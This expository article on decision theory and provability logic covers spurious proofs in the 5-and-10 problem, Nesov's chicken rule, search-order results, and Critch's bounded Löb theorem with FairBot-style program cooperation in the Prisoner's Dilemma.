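This proves □Five → Five in PA. By Löb's theorem PA proves Five, and if PA is sound, the agent takes the five.

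Lines 4 and 5 depend on the order in which the agent tests payoffs. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps can't always be available. If they were, the same reasoning with the notes swapped would prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

### A valid proof from a malicious finder

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program searches for proofs. The agent receives a text and checks whether it is a valid proof that some action is best, meaning that the agent gets u dollars if it takes the action and at most u if it doesn't. If the text passes, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it decides in some other way.

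The text comes from a proof finder called Q, which looks only for a proof of this sentence:

**X.** If the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it does not, it gets at most 5 dollars.

The second half looks false, since the agent could have had ten dollars. But PA proves X:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q goes through all possible proofs, so it finds one and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes the five.
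3. The agent gets 5 dollars, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its "if" part is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true.

PA can formalize both programs and this reasoning, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it also proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes the five.

Checking the proof more carefully would not help, because every line is correct. Explicit reflection lets the agent correctly conclude that X is true. The dam's builder could rely on checked proofs because finding a proof of Safe(12) doesn't affect whether schedule 12 would flood the valley, but X is true only because the agent acts on a proof of it.

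PA also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10, and that otherwise it gets at most $10. If the finder had given the agent this proof, the agent would have received $10. The sentence corresponding to X would then be false, and PA, if sound, would not prove it. PA's theorem set is the same whichever finder the agent uses, so to predict what the agent will do, we also need to know which proof it receives first.

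A finder can do the same harm by accident. Suppose the paying program runs a long calculation before it pays out the ten dollars. The direct proof that the ten is better must include that calculation, but a proof of X can skip it because the agent never takes the ten. If the finder tries to save time by starting with actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the proof of X first. If the calculation ended by paying nothing, the agent might still take the five because of a spurious proof, but the five would be the better choice.

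### Doing what one has been proved not to do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent spurious proofs. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combines the rule with an oracle for a formal system S:

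1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

If S is sound, step 1 never applies, because it would make the agent do something S had proved it wouldn't do. So S proves neither ¬Five nor ¬Ten. S also can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, since Ten → pay=10 and Ten → pay=0 together imply ¬Ten. S can prove Ten → pay=10 and Five → pay=5 from the paying program's text, so the agent finds these proofs and takes the ten.

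Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. The agent's choice is predicted by running its program, and a second box contains $1,000,000 if the prediction is that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, the second box is empty. S can prove from the text of the set-up that an agent that takes only the second box gets $1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. By the same argument as before, these are the only payoffs S proves, so the agent takes only the second box, even though taking both seems to gain an extra $1,000 whatever the second box contains.

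Consistency is not enough for this argument. Let S be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), and suppose that step 1 checks the ten before the five. S proves □A for every A, so it proves that the agent will find a proof of ¬Ten and take the ten. It therefore proves ¬Five. If PA is consistent, however, S doesn't prove ¬Ten, so the oracle correctly answers yes for ¬Five and no for ¬Ten, and the agent takes the five.

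The agent could instead try to recognise spurious conditionals and ignore them. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a reader suggested calling "if P, then Q" silly when some refutation of P or proof of Q is shorter than every proof of the conditional. Another participant replied that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs.

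### Agents that know their own search order

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how search order affects one class of agents. For each action, these agents use an oracle for PA to test the possible payoffs in a known order, and they keep the first that passes. They then take the action with the highest kept payoff, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the payoff depends only on the action taken and that PA can prove the true payoff for each action.

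For each action, only the true payoff and the first payoff tested affect what the agent does. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, PA also proves every conditional about the action, so the agent keeps the first payoff it tests. Otherwise, the agent keeps the true payoff.

With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than two numbers, the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff it tests for the worse action. Here are some results for the two notes, if the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the ten:

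| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Note the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five |
| 10 | 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | ten |
| 0 | 10 | ten |
| 10 | 10 | ten |

For any finite number of actions, Benson-Tilsen gives a simple procedure that predicts the agent's choice by comparing these numbers, without consulting the oracle.

The order in the fourth row works for these payoffs but not for all payoffs. If the notes were mislabelled, so that taking the "five" paid 10 dollars and taking the "ten" paid 5, the agent would still take the "ten". Benson-Tilsen proves that to guarantee the best action whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must test the highest possible payoff first for every action. If there is no highest payoff, it can start with an imaginary infinite one.

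This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take the ten. The agent would then keep an infinite payoff for the ten and take some action for which it had kept such a payoff. PA would have proved that this action pays an infinite amount, which is false. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take a given action, and the payoffs the agent keeps are all true.

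*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar agent. For each payoff, from best to worst, it checks each action and takes the first one that PA proves would give that payoff. This protects the agent from spurious proofs about its own actions, but it doesn't work as a general account of which action is best. Suppose High gives a payoff of 3, Med gives 2 and Low gives 1, and we use the same procedure to find the best action for a program that always takes Low. PA proves that the program never takes Med, so it proves "if the program takes Med, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it picks Med.

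### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds Nesov's rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It also isn't clear that an agent able to edit its program would keep the rule. The rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, which would have to ask what happens if they take an action they are certain not to take. An obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. In one framework that Benson-Tilsen considers, this rule may only give such actions an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

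The only self-knowledge the agent has to give up is a proof in advance that it will reject one of the actions. It can still prove what each action would yield, which is what it needs to decide. This loss would matter more to an agent that must plan around its own later choices.

A more serious problem is that the rule can make an agent misjudge an action. Suppose the ten-dollar note is worth nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and ten dollars otherwise. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that an agent following Nesov's rule won't take the note, so the note is worth ten dollars. But if the agent uses PA, it takes the five. Let Y be the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, PA proves that it won't".

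1. Suppose PA proves Y. Then PA also proves Ten → pay=0, because the note is worthless in the case that Y describes.
2. Suppose the agent takes the ten although PA does not prove ¬Ten. Then step 1 of its program did not apply, and it chose the ten by comparing payoffs.
3. The payoffs it found were 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. If PA had proved any other payoff for either action, it would also have proved that the agent wouldn't take that action, and step 1 would have applied.
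4. The agent would then have taken the five, which contradicts line 2. So if it takes the ten, PA proves ¬Ten, and Y is true.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □Y → Y and therefore Y. The agent finds a proof that taking the ten would pay nothing, so it takes the five.

According to PA, an agent following Nesov's rule takes the ten only if PA has proved that it won't and the agent acts against that proof. Benson-Tilsen's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. But payoffs often depend on other people's predictions, and a predictor might use proofs. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may also be too weak to provide the proofs an agent needs when others are searching for proofs about that agent.

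### Cooperation by proof

No program can act as an oracle for PA, so a real agent has to stop searching at some point. Slepnev called a limit on proof length a "magic constant" and disliked it because he saw no way to derive the right value from the agent's situation. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that self-fulfilling proofs exist even with a limit and can help the agents that find them.

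Critch's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his version, the players are programs that can read each other's text before they choose.

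One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Critch's FairBot(k) instead searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot(k) never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

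When FairBot(k) plays against itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because it seems that each copy must wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so neither can find one and both defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

If we ignore the limit on proof length, Löb's theorem explains why the copies cooperate. Let A be "both copies cooperate". If A has a proof, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and A is true. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. With the limit, this argument is not enough, because A must have a proof of at most k symbols.

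### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch writes □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols in the proof system S". S must be able to describe every computable function and express the number k in about log k symbols. It must also allow abbreviations, so that a proof can reuse a long expression without writing it out each time.

He also needs a function E such that, if a sentence has a proof of k symbols, S can prove in at most E(k) symbols that such a proof exists. Critch expects E(k) to grow only in proportion to k in practical theorem provers, because checking a proof mostly consists of comparing strings.

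**Bounded Löb theorem (2016 version).** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Suppose S proves the single statement that □p(k) → p(k) for all k, where f(k) is the limit on □. Then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k greater than k̂.

The proof follows the derivation of Löb's theorem and keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

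1. A version of the diagonalization lemma supplies a formula B(k) that S proves equivalent to "if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose B(k) has such a proof. S can prove that it exists in about E(g(k)) symbols. Combining this with the proof of B(k) gives a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) symbols.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true. So for large k, if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). By line 1, this is B(k).
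4. S has now proved B(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length. To prove it for a particular k, one only has to substitute that number, which takes about log k more symbols.
5. For large k this is fewer than g(k) symbols, so by line 3, p(k) is true.

Line 4 shows why the search does not go on forever. A proof about FairBot with a limit of a billion symbols can use a general argument about all limits and then substitute one billion, so it need not describe a billion steps of searching.

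For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and f(k) is k. FairBot(k) is programmed to cooperate if it finds a proof of p(k) within the limit, so the theorem applies.

Two different programs can also cooperate. Critch calls a program *fair* if S proves that it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The allowed proof length must grow with the length of the opponent's text, so that a long program isn't at a disadvantage. Under certain conditions on the lengths, any two fair programs cooperate once both their proof-length limits are large enough, even if they are written in different programming languages.

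Critch argues that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. This answers the suggestion that FairBot should defect at the last moment, once its opponent has found the proof and can no longer change its action. A program that defected at the last moment would have different source code from FairBot's, and if S is sound, FairBot would find no proof that this program cooperates. As in the 5-and-10 problem, the mistake is to assume that the agent's action can change while every proof about it stays the same.

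A small change to FairBot's rule can reverse the result. CupodBot(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise it cooperates. For large k, two copies of CupodBot both defect, because a proof that they defect would make them do so, even though the rule looks more generous than FairBot's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use symmetry to work out what happens when FairBot, which they call DupocBot, plays CupodBot. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

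### The step that needed repair

In July 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem while checking a list of open problems for Levine. It proposed a repair, and Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine's list now includes the problem of establishing the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, for a specific proof system and a specific way of coding proofs as numbers.

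The 2016 version assumes that f in fact grows fast enough, but line 2 of the proof requires S to prove this for all large k. This appears to be what Levine means by internal domination, and the theorem fails without it. For a counterexample, let p(k) be 0=1 for every k, and let f be computed by a program that checks every text of at most k symbols. The program outputs 0 if any of them is a proof of 0=1 in S, and k otherwise.

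If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, so it grows fast enough. S can also prove that 0=1 never has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, because either 0=1 has no proof of up to k symbols, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. The theorem's assumption therefore holds, since the "if" part of □p(k) → p(k) is always false. But the conclusion would be that S proves 0=1. The example is possible because S can't prove that f keeps growing without proving its own consistency.

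FairBot's f(k) is just k, and S can prove that k grows faster than any multiple of log k. The argument still needs a proof of suitable bounds on E for a specific proof system. Levine reports that *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Duclaux and others, proves a version of Critch's theorem in Lean for a specially designed proof system. According to its abstract, the paper covers nine programs, and an automated procedure reproved 40 of the 45 results about how pairs of them play. The later paper by Duclaux and colleagues uses PA with one added axiom about the two actions, and also proves in Lean that FairBot cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k.

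Nobody knows how large k has to be. The theorem guarantees that a threshold k̂ exists, but Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem, even for two copies of FairBot. Levine also poses a more general problem about proof lengths in Löb's theorem. If someone solved it with a polynomial bound with explicit constants, a programmer could work out how long a search to allow. Without such a bound, we don't know whether a FairBot that can search through proofs of up to a million symbols would cooperate with its copy or defect. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two particular programs, and using a computer to find the smallest k at which they cooperate.

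### Proofs that a search has failed

FairBot cooperates with its copy because a proof search succeeds. Some programs cooperate only because a search fails, and a limit on proof length makes their cooperation harder to prove. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with AntiBot(k), which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

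If S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects, because finding a proof that it defects would make it cooperate. So "AntiBot defects" is true, but all its proofs are longer than the limit, as with the sentence δₙ behind Friedman's bound. Proving that a search has failed can therefore require a proof longer than any the search considered.

This matters when FairBot meets CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. FairBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. That proof has to fit within FairBot's own limit of k symbols and show that a search with the same limit failed.

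Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot finds such a proof for large k, then S can prove in about k symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction about k symbols long. As far as they know, it is an open question whether S has such short proofs of Con(S, n). Pudlák's polynomial bounds don't settle it, because a polynomial in n can be much larger than n. They therefore work out the results for both cases. If the proof is short enough for FairBot to find, FairBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate. If it isn't, CupodTrollBot still cooperates but FairBot defects, because FairBot can't prove in time that CupodTrollBot's search will fail.
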